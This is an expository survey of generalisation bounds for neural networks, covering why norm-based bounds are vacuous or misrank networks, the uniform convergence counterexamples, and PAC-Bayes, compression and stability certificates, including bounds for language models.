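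In such a layer, weight decay controls how fast the weights change direction. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight matrix W and has size G/|W|, where G depends only on the direction of W. Each step therefore adds η²G²/|W|² to the squared norm, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ|W|². The two effects cancel when |W|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). If G stays the same, multiplying the step size by 16 doubles the norm, whether or not the function has become more complex. Batch normalisation, a common type of normalisation, uses fixed averages at test time. We can multiply these into the weights and compute M for the resulting network, but weight decay does not penalise that product.

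## How close do the bounds come to the test error of trained networks?

A generalisation bound can fail by being vacuous or by changing in the wrong direction and so ranking networks incorrectly. A bound equal to 100 times the test error would exceed 1, and so be vacuous, for any network with an error over 1%, but it would still rank the networks correctly. A bound of 0.9 for every network would not be vacuous but would be useless for comparing them.

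### The norm product before training

The standard initialisation for ReLU networks draws each weight independently with mean zero and variance 2/h. In a ten-layer network with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix in each layer, this variance is 0.002. The million squared weights in each layer then sum to about 2,000, so each layer's Frobenius norm is about 45. The norm product M over the ten layers is therefore about 2,000⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶, before training. With 50,000 examples of length at most 1, the complexity term from Theorem 1 falls below 1 only if the margin is above about 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

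The Frobenius product greatly overstates how much the network stretches its input. With this variance, each matrix doubles the squared length of its input on average, and the ReLU then halves it, so an input of length 1 still has a length of about 1 after many layers. The spectral norm of each matrix is about 2.8, and the product of the ten spectral norms is about 33,000, which is much closer to the actual factor of about 1 but still far too large. The path norm is only a slight improvement, at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for a single output, compared with a Frobenius product of about 10¹⁵.

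At a margin of 10, the complexity term would be below 1 if each of the ten Frobenius norms were about 1.7, which is 1/26 of its initial value. There is no obvious reason why training without weight decay would shrink the norms that much.

Measurements on trained networks agree with this calculation. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) evaluated the best Rademacher bounds then available for ReLU networks and found them vacuous for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Classical bounds based on the number of parameters were already vacuous on MNIST with 72 hidden units in the first layer. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) still describes norm-based bounds as vacuous in most practical cases.

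### Ranking networks

A vacuous bound could still show why one network generalises better than another. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes the hope that norms would explain the difference, because they can distinguish networks trained on random labels from those trained on true ones.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment changes only the labels. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different training settings and architectures, and checked how well over 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did poorly. The product of spectral norms tended to rank the networks in the wrong order, with larger values for those with smaller gaps.

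Because an average over thousands of networks can hide systematic failures, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued for judging a measure by how it performs under the least favourable change of settings. Every measure they tested failed under at least one change. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, cite both studies as evidence that measures of flatness, which record how much perturbing a network's weights changes its performance, are among the more promising predictors of the generalisation gap.

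Norm-based bounds can incorrectly rank networks trained with different batch sizes (the number of examples in each step of SGD). In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks on 16,384 MNIST images and varied the batch size. Smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

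### Bounds that grow with the training set

In a bound of the form M/√n, M is a property of the trained network, so it can change with the number of training examples n. The bound may therefore not improve as n increases. Nagarajan and Kolter measured how M changes with n. Their main experiment used fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024, trained on different numbers of MNIST images with a batch size of 1. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10, so that the margin term in the bounds was the same for every n.

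The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Nagarajan and Kolter put these measurements into the versions of the covering bound and the PAC-Bayes bound that use distance from initialisation. Despite the factor 1/√n, both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. They grew faster for networks of width 128 (n^0.94) and width 2,000 (n^0.79).

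The bounds behaved better in some other settings. The table shows the measured rates and the factors by which the bounds and the test error would change with 16 times as many examples.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error | Bounds, 16 times the data | Test error, 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) | × 6.6 | × 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.07) | n^(−0.35) | × 0.83 | × 0.38 |
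| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) | × 0.53 | × 0.30 |

Nagarajan and Kolter measured how far the weights lay from zero in a six-layer network of width 256, though they did not plot the bound of Golowich and colleagues. Above about 8,000 examples, this distance (the square root of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms) grew as n^0.42. If the norms of all six layers grew at that rate, M would grow as n^2.5 and the bound in Theorem 1 as n², whereas the bound would stay almost constant if only one layer's norm did. In the main experiment the first layer grew fastest, which suggests that the bound's growth rate is somewhere between these two cases.

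Raising the margin γ with n did not cancel the growth of the norms, although the margins of most training examples also grow with n. When Nagarajan and Kolter set γ to the median training margin, it grew only as n^0.2 and the bounds still grew as n^0.48. This choice also counts half of the training examples as errors. The distance from initialisation and the spectral product still grew at least as fast as n^0.3 with squared loss, so their growth does not depend on the cross-entropy loss, which enlarging the weights can always lower once a network fits its data.

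They also tested whether a less troubling effect, which they call pseudo-overfitting, could explain the growth of the bounds, and found it too small. A network pseudo-overfits if it has a simple decision boundary but produces unusually large outputs close to each training example. Its training margins would then be much larger than its test margins, which alone would make any margin-based bound too large. The measured difference between average training and test margins was well below 10 for large n and fell as n^(−0.33).

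### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself, although these measurements might mean only that researchers have yet to find the right norm. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first part, 2yu, determines the label y, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is noise, made up of D normal coordinates of variance 32/D, with a squared length close to 32.

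Training starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 that increases y·(w·x) on every example. The weights on the first part become 2nu, and the weights on the noise part become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. On any example, the first part contributes 2n · 2|u|² = 4 to the margin. The noise in a new example is nearly at right angles to the noise weights, and its contribution has a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier therefore makes about four errors per 100,000 new examples. On a training example, the noise vector is one of the terms in the noise weights, so it adds its own squared length of 32. Reversing the noise in that example and keeping everything else the same changes the 32 to −32.

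| Example | From the first part | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training, with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every reversed example wrong, yet the reversed training set is as probable as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric.

This makes uniform convergence bounds nearly vacuous, even in their most favourable form. That form covers only the classifiers that training produces on typical training sets, and nearly all of these classifiers have tiny test errors. It can also ignore a fraction δ of unusual training sets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, some training set and its reversed version both remain. The classifier trained on the first has an expected error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the second. A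 guarantee that covers every remaining pair of classifier and training set must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between the two errors.

The norm bound for linear predictors fails numerically in the same way. The squared length of the weights is about 4n + 32n = 36n, so M is about 6√n. With B ≈ 5.7 and γ = 36, the complexity term 2BM/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n, because the growth of M cancels the factor 1/√n.

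In this example, the error on the sample is far above the expected error. A gap in this direction is harmless, and a purely one-sided bound could in principle ignore it. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques, including the PAC-Bayes bounds for single networks that they examine, control the gap in both directions at once. Rademacher complexity does so because its random signs are symmetric.

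### The same effect in a ReLU network

A second example, unlike the linear one, has no coordinates that carry only noise. The inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point is labelled by the sphere it lies on. Nagarajan and Kolter trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 of these points, using a batch size of 64.

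The test error fell as n^(−0.5). Moving each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and giving it that sphere's label produced a bad data set. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them, even when there were about 60,000. Its decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere but bends around the training points. These bends rarely cause errors on new points because few new points are close to a training point.

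If the outer sphere has radius 2, the network classifies the moved points correctly and the argument no longer applies. The effect also weakens if n is too large for the size of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter nevertheless conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one, and that only the small-scale complexity makes uniform convergence fail.

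### Responses to the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter say explicitly that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay, which favours small Frobenius norms. However, it would still fail in their linear example. If the noise vectors were exactly at right angles to one another and of equal length, every training example would play the same role, so weight decay of any strength would give the same weights as the single gradient step, up to a constant factor. The smallest-norm classifier relies on the noise because the noise part of the input is much longer than the informative part. In ReLU networks, weight decay might smooth out the bends in the decision boundary, but their experiments do not test this.

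*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) uses uniform convergence to bound the error of a simpler substitute for the trained classifier, then separately bounds how much the two classifiers differ. In the linear example, we can form the substitute by setting all the noise weights to zero. The substitute makes no errors and disagrees with the trained classifier on only about four new inputs per 100,000, so the trained classifier's error is at most that. It is difficult to find a substitute for a real network, where no weights are labelled as noise. Nagarajan and Kolter anticipated part of this defence, and objected that a bound for a modified classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises.

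We can also weaken uniform convergence by asking for a guarantee only for predictors that fit the given sample perfectly. This excludes the counterexample, which depends on a classifier with a large error on a sample it was not trained on. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies this weaker requirement for linear regression with noisy labels. In its model, the usual two-sided guarantee cannot explain why the smallest-norm fit predicts well, but a guarantee restricted to perfect fits of limited norm can. Deep ReLU networks would need their own proof, since a class with a norm limit may also contain perfect fits that predict badly.

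Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) go further in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They regard the argument as a strong reason to expect that no method based on uniform convergence will explain generalisation, and turn to algorithmic stability instead. But the examples show only that good generalisation can occur without uniform convergence, not that this happens in every network people train.

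### No bound is tight for every distribution

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2024) proves a limit that applies beyond uniform convergence. If a network has enough capacity to fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for all data distributions and all training algorithms. This limit applies to every norm-based and margin-based bound.

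A simplified version of the argument compares two distributions. Suppose a network fits all n training examples in a two-class problem where the number of possible inputs is far larger than n. Under the first distribution, the network labels every input correctly, so its error is 0. Under the second, coin tosses made in advance determine the label of every input outside the training set, so the network's error is about 1/2. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any bound computed from them is also the same. To be valid in the second case, the bound must be at least about 1/2, so it exceeds the true error in the first case by at least that much.

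A bound can avoid this by using information about the training algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off there too. If an algorithm is accurate enough on certain distributions, no bound for that algorithm is tight on all of them. These theorems still allow a norm-based bound to be tight for ordinary images and ordinary training, but its tightness would depend on some property of the images that a proof valid for all distributions cannot assume.

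### Bounds below 1 for one hidden layer

The best numerical results are for networks with one hidden layer, which have few norms to multiply. Biggs and Guedj obtained PAC-Bayes bounds below 1 for such networks trained by ordinary SGD in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* describes Biggs and Guedj's result as the first non-vacuous bound that applies directly to the trained network. Earlier non-vacuous bounds covered networks with random weights or compressed versions of the trained network.

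PAC-Bayes theory naturally covers random predictors, so we write the trained network as a majority vote of random ones. Suppose there are two classes and the activation is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. We pick a hidden neuron with probability proportional to the size of its outgoing weight, add normal noise to its incoming weights, and use the sign of its weighted input as a vote. If the outgoing weight is negative, we reverse the vote. For a suitable noise level, the average vote is exactly the network's output divided by the sum of the absolute values of the hidden neurons' outgoing weights. When the network is wrong, at least half of the random votes are wrong, so the network's error is at most twice the average error of a random vote.

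That factor of 2 would make the bound much looser if we used single votes. Suppose the average vote on some input is 0.2 in favour of the correct class. A single vote is then wrong with probability 0.4, which doubles to 0.8. The majority of 25 independent votes is wrong with probability about 0.15, which doubles to about 0.31. But using 25 votes also makes the KL divergence 25 times as large, so the best number of votes depends on how confident the network is.

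For networks with several classes, a related construction gives a bound of roughly

2 · (average training error of the random predictors) + constant · (β|W₁ − W₁⁰| + |W₂ − W₂⁰|)/√n

where |·| is the Frobenius norm, β is the length to which we scale the inputs, and W₁⁰ and W₂⁰ are reference weights. The simplest reference is the initial weights. Biggs and Guedj also used part of the training data to train a second network in the same way, took its weights as the reference, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. The bound is then small if SGD ends at nearly the same weights with or without those examples.

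The table gives their results for erf and GELU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), and for erf networks on two-class versions of both.

| Activation and task | Test error | Bound, reference fixed in advance | Bound, reference from part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf, two-class MNIST | 0.038 | 0.837 | 0.286 | 0.5 |
| erf, two-class Fashion-MNIST | 0.085 | 0.426 | 0.297 | 0.5 |
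| erf, MNIST | 0.046 | 0.772 | 0.490 | 0.9 |
| erf, Fashion-MNIST | 0.150 | 0.984 | 0.727 | 0.9 |
| GELU, MNIST | 0.043 | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.9 |
| GELU, Fashion-MNIST | 0.153 | 0.976 | 0.568 | 0.9 |

All twelve bounds are below 1, but three of those with a fixed reference are above the error rate of random guessing. The bounds with a reference from the data are all below that rate, at between 3.5 and 11 times the test error. An ordinary test gives a much stronger guarantee. With 10,000 test images and an observed error of 0.043, the true error is below about 0.058 with 99% confidence. The bounds are useful because they link good performance to a measurable property of training, which is how little the final weights depend on part of the data.

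The bounds also do not rank the networks in exactly the same order as their test errors. With a fixed reference, the two-class MNIST network has the lowest test error of the erf networks but the second-highest bound.

Unlimited data would not close the gap between these bounds and the test error, because the bounds multiply the training error of the noisy networks by 2. Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid this factor for networks with smooth activations and smooth losses. They take the difference between the loss of the network with the average weights and the average loss of the noisy networks, and bound how much it can change between the training data and new data. The term added to the bound for passing from the noisy networks to the single network then goes to zero as n grows, and it depends on how flat the network's output is around its weights.

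### A path norm measured from the initial weights

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a bound that covers the ReLU itself. For one hidden layer and one output, it depends on the path norm of the change in the weights:

κ = |a₁||w₁ − w₁⁰| + … + |a_h||w_h − w_h⁰|

where w_j⁰ is the initial value of the incoming weight vector w_j. Let A be the typical length (root mean square) of the hidden layer's output on the training inputs before training, and let |a| be the length of the vector of outgoing weights. Up to logarithms and a confidence term, the generalisation gap for a loss with slope at most 1 is of order

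(A|a| + Bκ)/√n

The first term accounts for new ways of combining the initial neurons, and the second for how far the neurons have moved.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most |a| times the Frobenius distance from the initial weights, and it can be much smaller. If all outgoing weights equal 1/√h and only one neuron has moved from its initial weights, κ is smaller than this bound by a factor of √h, which is 512 for a width of h = 2¹⁸ = 262,144.

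The usual peeling proof does not work because doubling the change in a neuron's weights need not double the change in its output. Lei and Xie divide each neuron's change in output by the distance its weights have moved, then group the neurons by that distance, doubling the limit from one group to the next. Within a group, the scaled changes have a complexity of order B/√n. Taking the worst case over all groups and neurons adds only a term that depends on the logarithm of the width. They treat neurons whose weights have hardly moved as a separate case.

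They tested the bound on two binary classification tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. They scaled every input to length 1 and trained ReLU networks by SGD with momentum and a batch size of 256. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Network width ranged from 64 to 2¹⁸ for MNIST and from 64 to 2¹⁷ for CIFAR-10, with five runs for each setting.

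Lei and Xie computed their bound and eight earlier ones with all constants included, with one exception. They left the smoothness parameter out of Magen and Shamir's bound because that parameter is infinite for the ReLU. Only Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1 in every setting. The largest network had more than 2 × 10⁸ weights, or about 20,000 per training image. The path norm of the change in the weights hardly depended on the width and was much smaller than that of the weights themselves.

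Width is a major obstacle for the Frobenius bound because the product of the layers' norms can grow with width even before training. If the initial weights in each layer have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to that layer, the product is 2√h for a network of width h. This is 16 at a width of 64 and 1,024 at a width of 2¹⁸. With 13,007 examples and a margin of 1, the complexity term from Theorem 1 is about 0.75 at the smaller width and 48 at the larger.

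The new bound is also useful only when κ is small. At the largest width, each unit of κ adds between 0.08 and 0.28 to the bound, depending on how nearly parallel the inputs are. Even without the other terms, the bound would exceed 1 at κ = 12 in the best case and at κ = 3 in the worst. The early stopping rule and the low learning rate of 0.001 help keep κ small. A network trained until it fits every example, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, might move much further.

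The quantity that stayed below 1 also bounds only the gap between the test error and the margin loss on the training set. A bound on the test error itself is the sum of that quantity and the margin loss. With two classes, this sum guarantees better accuracy than random guessing only if it is below 0.5.

The experiments vary the width but not the number of examples n, so they do not test whether κ grows with n, as the distance from initialisation did in Nagarajan and Kolter's networks. They also do not include random labels, for which a useful bound should be much larger. Lei and Xie name deeper networks and convolutional networks as open cases. With more layers, a bound like this would also have to limit how much later layers magnify a change in earlier ones, which is usually done by multiplying norms across layers.

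## What do approaches that do not use weight norms achieve?

For networks with several layers, norm-based bounds multiply the layers' norms together and are usually far above 1. Other approaches avoid this product by testing the network on fresh data, counting its parameters, finding a short description of it, or analysing the training algorithm. They can provide a certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on the error of one trained network, or an explanation, which identifies a property of the network, the data or the training that keeps the gap between training and test error small. An explanation can therefore also predict how the gap changes with more data or with random labels.

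### Testing on held-out data

Suppose that we set aside m labelled examples, train on the rest and then test the finished network. The network does not depend on the test examples, so we do not need uniform convergence. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.015. When errors are rare, the exact binomial distribution gives a smaller limit. This limit is the largest error rate at which a test would produce that few errors or fewer with probability at least δ. For 130 errors in 10,000 examples it is about 0.016, and for no errors it is 0.00046. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, point out that such a count cannot give a tighter limit.

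This guarantee holds for any network, however large its weights, and is usually the best one available. But it does not explain why a network generalises. In the random-label experiment, a test shows that the network trained on true labels predicts better, without showing what distinguishes the two networks.

The bound also fails if the choice of network depends on the test examples. If we test 1,000 networks and keep the best, we must allow each one a failure probability of δ/1,000, which raises the added term from 0.015 to 0.024. For N networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln N + ln(1/δ). Because ln N grows slowly, we can even use the training set as the test set, provided that training chooses from a small enough set of networks. Parameter counts and description lengths are two ways to limit the size of that set.

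### Counting parameters

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, but it can label n inputs in only finitely many ways. If N is the largest number of labellings it can produce, Rademacher complexity gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √( 2 ln N / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

If the VC dimension v (the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way) is at most n, then ln N is at most v·ln(en/v).

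Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order P·L·ln P. They also construct networks for which it is at least of order P·L·ln(P/L). The explicit upper bound is

v ≤ L + (P₁ + … + P_L) · log₂( 4eU · log₂(2eU) )

where P_j is the number of parameters in the first j layers, and U is the number of units in the first layer, plus twice the number in the second, and so on. Parameters near the input count for more, because they appear in more of the terms P_j.

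In the construction behind the lower bound, the network stores labels as binary digits of its weights. Depth matters because the first layer selects a weight and the later layers read its digits one at a time. A thousand weights with 20 digits each hold 20,000 labels. By the formula of Bartlett and colleagues, a network with 103 layers and 1,642 parameters can label 20,000 points in every possible way. Reading the digits requires very steep functions, and hence large weights, which a tight norm limit would exclude.

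A network for MNIST with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and one output has 471,601 parameters, and the explicit bound gives v ≤ 15.3 million. The limit on the gap falls below 1 only with more than about 82 million images, whereas a typical MNIST training set has 55,000. A sharper theorem would not help much, since the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters.

Parameter counting gives a tighter bound than weight norms for small networks with large weights. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 121 parameters, and v is at most 2,224. A million examples guarantee a gap of at most 0.18 for any weights. With the same number of examples, the complexity term from Theorem 1 is 0.0053·BM/γ, which is smaller only if BM/γ is below about 33. If all 121 parameters have absolute value 10, M is about 3,500 and this term is at least 18 at a margin of 1.

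### From a short description to a guarantee

We can also count networks by the number of bits needed to describe them. Before training, we fix a code in which no network's description is the beginning of another's. The values of 2^(−length), summed over all networks in the code, are then at most 1, so we can allow a network with a C-bit description a failure probability of δ·2^(−C). With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code satisfies

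error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound with 2 ln C added to the numerator to account for encoding the length of the description.

With 55,000 examples, a description of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) adds 0.22 to the training error. The added term is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. Storing the MNIST network above at 32 bits per parameter would take 274 bits per example.

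A network's description length, unlike its parameter count, can depend on whether the labels are true or random. A network that fits n random two-class labels almost always needs a description of about n bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions for all 2ⁿ labellings. The added term is then about 0.59, which is consistent with a true error of 0.5.

To get a short description, researchers usually restrict training from the start. They write the weights as θ₀ + Az and train only the short vector z. A random number generator produces the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix A, so the description consists of the generator's seed and the entries of z, rounded to a few possible values. A related method, LoRA, restricts the change in each weight matrix to low rank. Lotfi and colleagues combine the two in SubLoRA.

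### Certificates for image classifiers

PAC-Bayes bounds work in a similar way, with the KL divergence in place of C ln 2. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy started from weights found by SGD, then adjusted the weights and the amount of noise in each one to minimise the bound. They used a two-class version of MNIST with 55,000 training images. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144, equivalent to about 7,400 bits. The bound on the noisy network's error was 0.161, and its test error was about 0.034. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. With random labels, the KL divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound to 1.35, which is vacuous.

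Later bounds are much tighter because they use part of the training set to choose the starting point. Bazinet and colleagues pre-trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 images available for training. They then added noise to the weights and trained on the rest. The noisy network had a test error of 11.3%, and the bound on its error was 14.0%. For a smaller convolutional network on MNIST, the test error was 0.8% and the bound was 2.3%.

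However, the KL divergence on CIFAR-10 was only 1.6, so the second stage of training had hardly changed the network. The bound was therefore close to an ordinary test of the pre-trained network on images it had not seen. Similarly, the best compression bound on CIFAR-10 came from a description of about 30 bytes, and the network improved only marginally, if at all, after pre-training. These bounds are good certificates, but they do not explain the pre-training, which produced most of what the networks learned.

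### Certifying the original network

Compression and noise produce a different network from the one people want to use, often a less accurate one. Bazinet and colleagues transfer the guarantee back to the original by treating the modified network as a surrogate. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + probability that they disagree

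A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. We can bound the second using only unlabelled images, because we can count disagreements without knowing the right answers and apply the binomial limit to the count. The original can have any architecture and any training method. The table shows the resulting guarantees at 99% confidence.

| Guarantee for the original network's error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
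|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Noisy surrogate (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The norm-based bound is the one Galanti and colleagues proved for sparse networks. The best surrogate on both data sets gets its own guarantee from an ordinary test.

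On CIFAR-10, the original network is more accurate than the compressed surrogate but has a weaker guarantee. The surrogate's test error is 15.0% and its error bound is 20.2%, compared with 5.8% and 35.1% for the original. The original correctly classifies many images that the surrogate gets wrong, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of images, and the inequality counts every disagreement as a possible error of the original. Testing the original on the 10,000 labelled test images would give an error bound of about 6.4%.

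The disagreement bound is also useful by itself for checking whether a compressed version of a model performs as well as the original. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, which were used to classify Amazon reviews. With 4 bits per weight, the best versions had error rates within about 2 percentage points of those of the full models.

### Language models

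A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but the compression bound requires one. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, which keeps the loss at or below log₂(V/α) bits for a vocabulary of V tokens. Uniform guessing alone has a loss of log₂ V, or 15.6 bits for GPT-2, so a bound above this level is vacuous.

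Tokens in the same text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pre-trained language models, on a corpus of over 9 billion tokens. The models included some with more than 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds.

However, the models they certified generated poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) includes a sample from the compressed GPT-2 with the best bound, which is a string of disconnected words and punctuation marks. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a bound based on documents requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold.

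*Unlocking Tokens* treats each token as an example, which permits milder compression, and its certified version of GPT-2 writes much more coherently. But the guarantee now concerns the expected loss if we drew a new next token after each passage of the training text, so it does not cover passages from new documents.

Finzi and colleagues sharpen the token-based bound and apply it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They use training checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, the description takes about 1/9 of a nat per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). For a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate the terms of the bound in a typical case:

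- 1.2 nats for the length of the description;
- 0.03 for the variation of the loss between tokens;
- 0.5 for mixing in uniform guesses;
- 0.1 for rounding the weights.

The total is 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives a guaranteed loss of about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. The older inequality uses the square root of the description length per token, which would raise the first term from 1.2 to about 2.6 nats.

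This bound also predicts that the guaranteed generalisation gap shrinks as models grow. The number of parameters per token stays constant, but the loss varies less and rounding does less damage. The guarantee applies to the rounded and smoothed model.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a learned dictionary rather than counting parameters. With a calibration set of 200,000, its upper bound on the loss is 14.8 bits for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.6 for guessing, and 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 18.0 for guessing. The measured losses are 7.4 and 6.4 bits, respectively. With a calibration set of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound is vacuous.

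The tightest recent certificates cover only fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The description of the fine-tuned model needs to include only its change from the starting model. With their 456,285 mathematics questions, a change described in 8,000 bits would add 0.08 to the bound.

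The bound depends on the final description, not on how training found it, so Zhu and colleagues trained in two steps. They trained a large set of changes by reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller set to imitate the result and rounded each number in the smaller set to one of five levels. The smaller set kept 84–97% of the larger set's performance. Training the smaller set directly by reinforcement learning instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

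The guarantees cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The data sets contained between about 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's.

These guarantees hold only for new tasks from the same distribution. They also require the starting model to be fixed in advance, so its pre-training must not have used the sampled tasks, which is hard to verify for public data. They do not explain the abilities the starting model already had.

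### Algorithmic stability

The stability arguments introduced earlier for smallest-norm networks also apply to other training methods. If replacing any one training example changes the loss on every possible example by at most ε, then the expected generalisation gap is at most ε.

This holds because a training example and a new example from the same distribution can be swapped without changing any probabilities. The expected loss on the new example therefore equals the expected loss on the old one after training with the new one in its place. The two training sets differ in only one example, so this expected loss is within ε of the expected training loss on the old example.

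For instance, if a predictor always outputs the average of n labels between 0 and 1, changing one label changes its output by at most 1/n and its squared loss by at most 2/n. With 1,000 examples, the expected generalisation gap is therefore at most 0.002. A lookup table is unstable because removing an example can change the table's answer for that example from correct to wrong.

Stability proofs for gradient descent compare two training runs whose data differ in one example and limit how far their weights drift apart. These proofs usually require a smooth activation, but the ReLU has a kink. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a stability result for deep smooth networks whose bound grows exponentially with depth. The result also requires a width of order 1/γ^(6L+4), where γ is a kind of margin. For three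 hidden layers and γ = 0.1, the width is of order 10²².

### Wide networks near their starting point

To cover the ReLU, Li and colleagues use the fact that a very wide network can fit its data with weights that stay close to their initial values. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden ReLUs with output weights of ±0.01, random incoming weights of variance 1 and inputs of length 1. Moving each neuron's incoming weights by 0.01 in a helpful direction can change the output by about 0.5, because the effects of about 5,000 active neurons add up, while the Frobenius distance moved is only 1.

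Such a small move can switch a neuron on or off only if its input was already within 0.01 of zero, as is true of about 0.8% of neurons. The output is therefore almost a linear function of the weights. Gradient descent then behaves as if it were training a linear predictor whose inputs are the gradients of the initial network's output. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

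Li and colleagues assume that some change in the weights, of total Frobenius norm 1, would raise the margin of every training example by at least γ if the network were exactly linear. They train all the hidden layers by gradient descent with logistic loss. Up to logarithms, the expected loss, averaged over the training steps, is of order

L⁶ / (nγ²)

where L counts the hidden layers. This falls as 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many examples.

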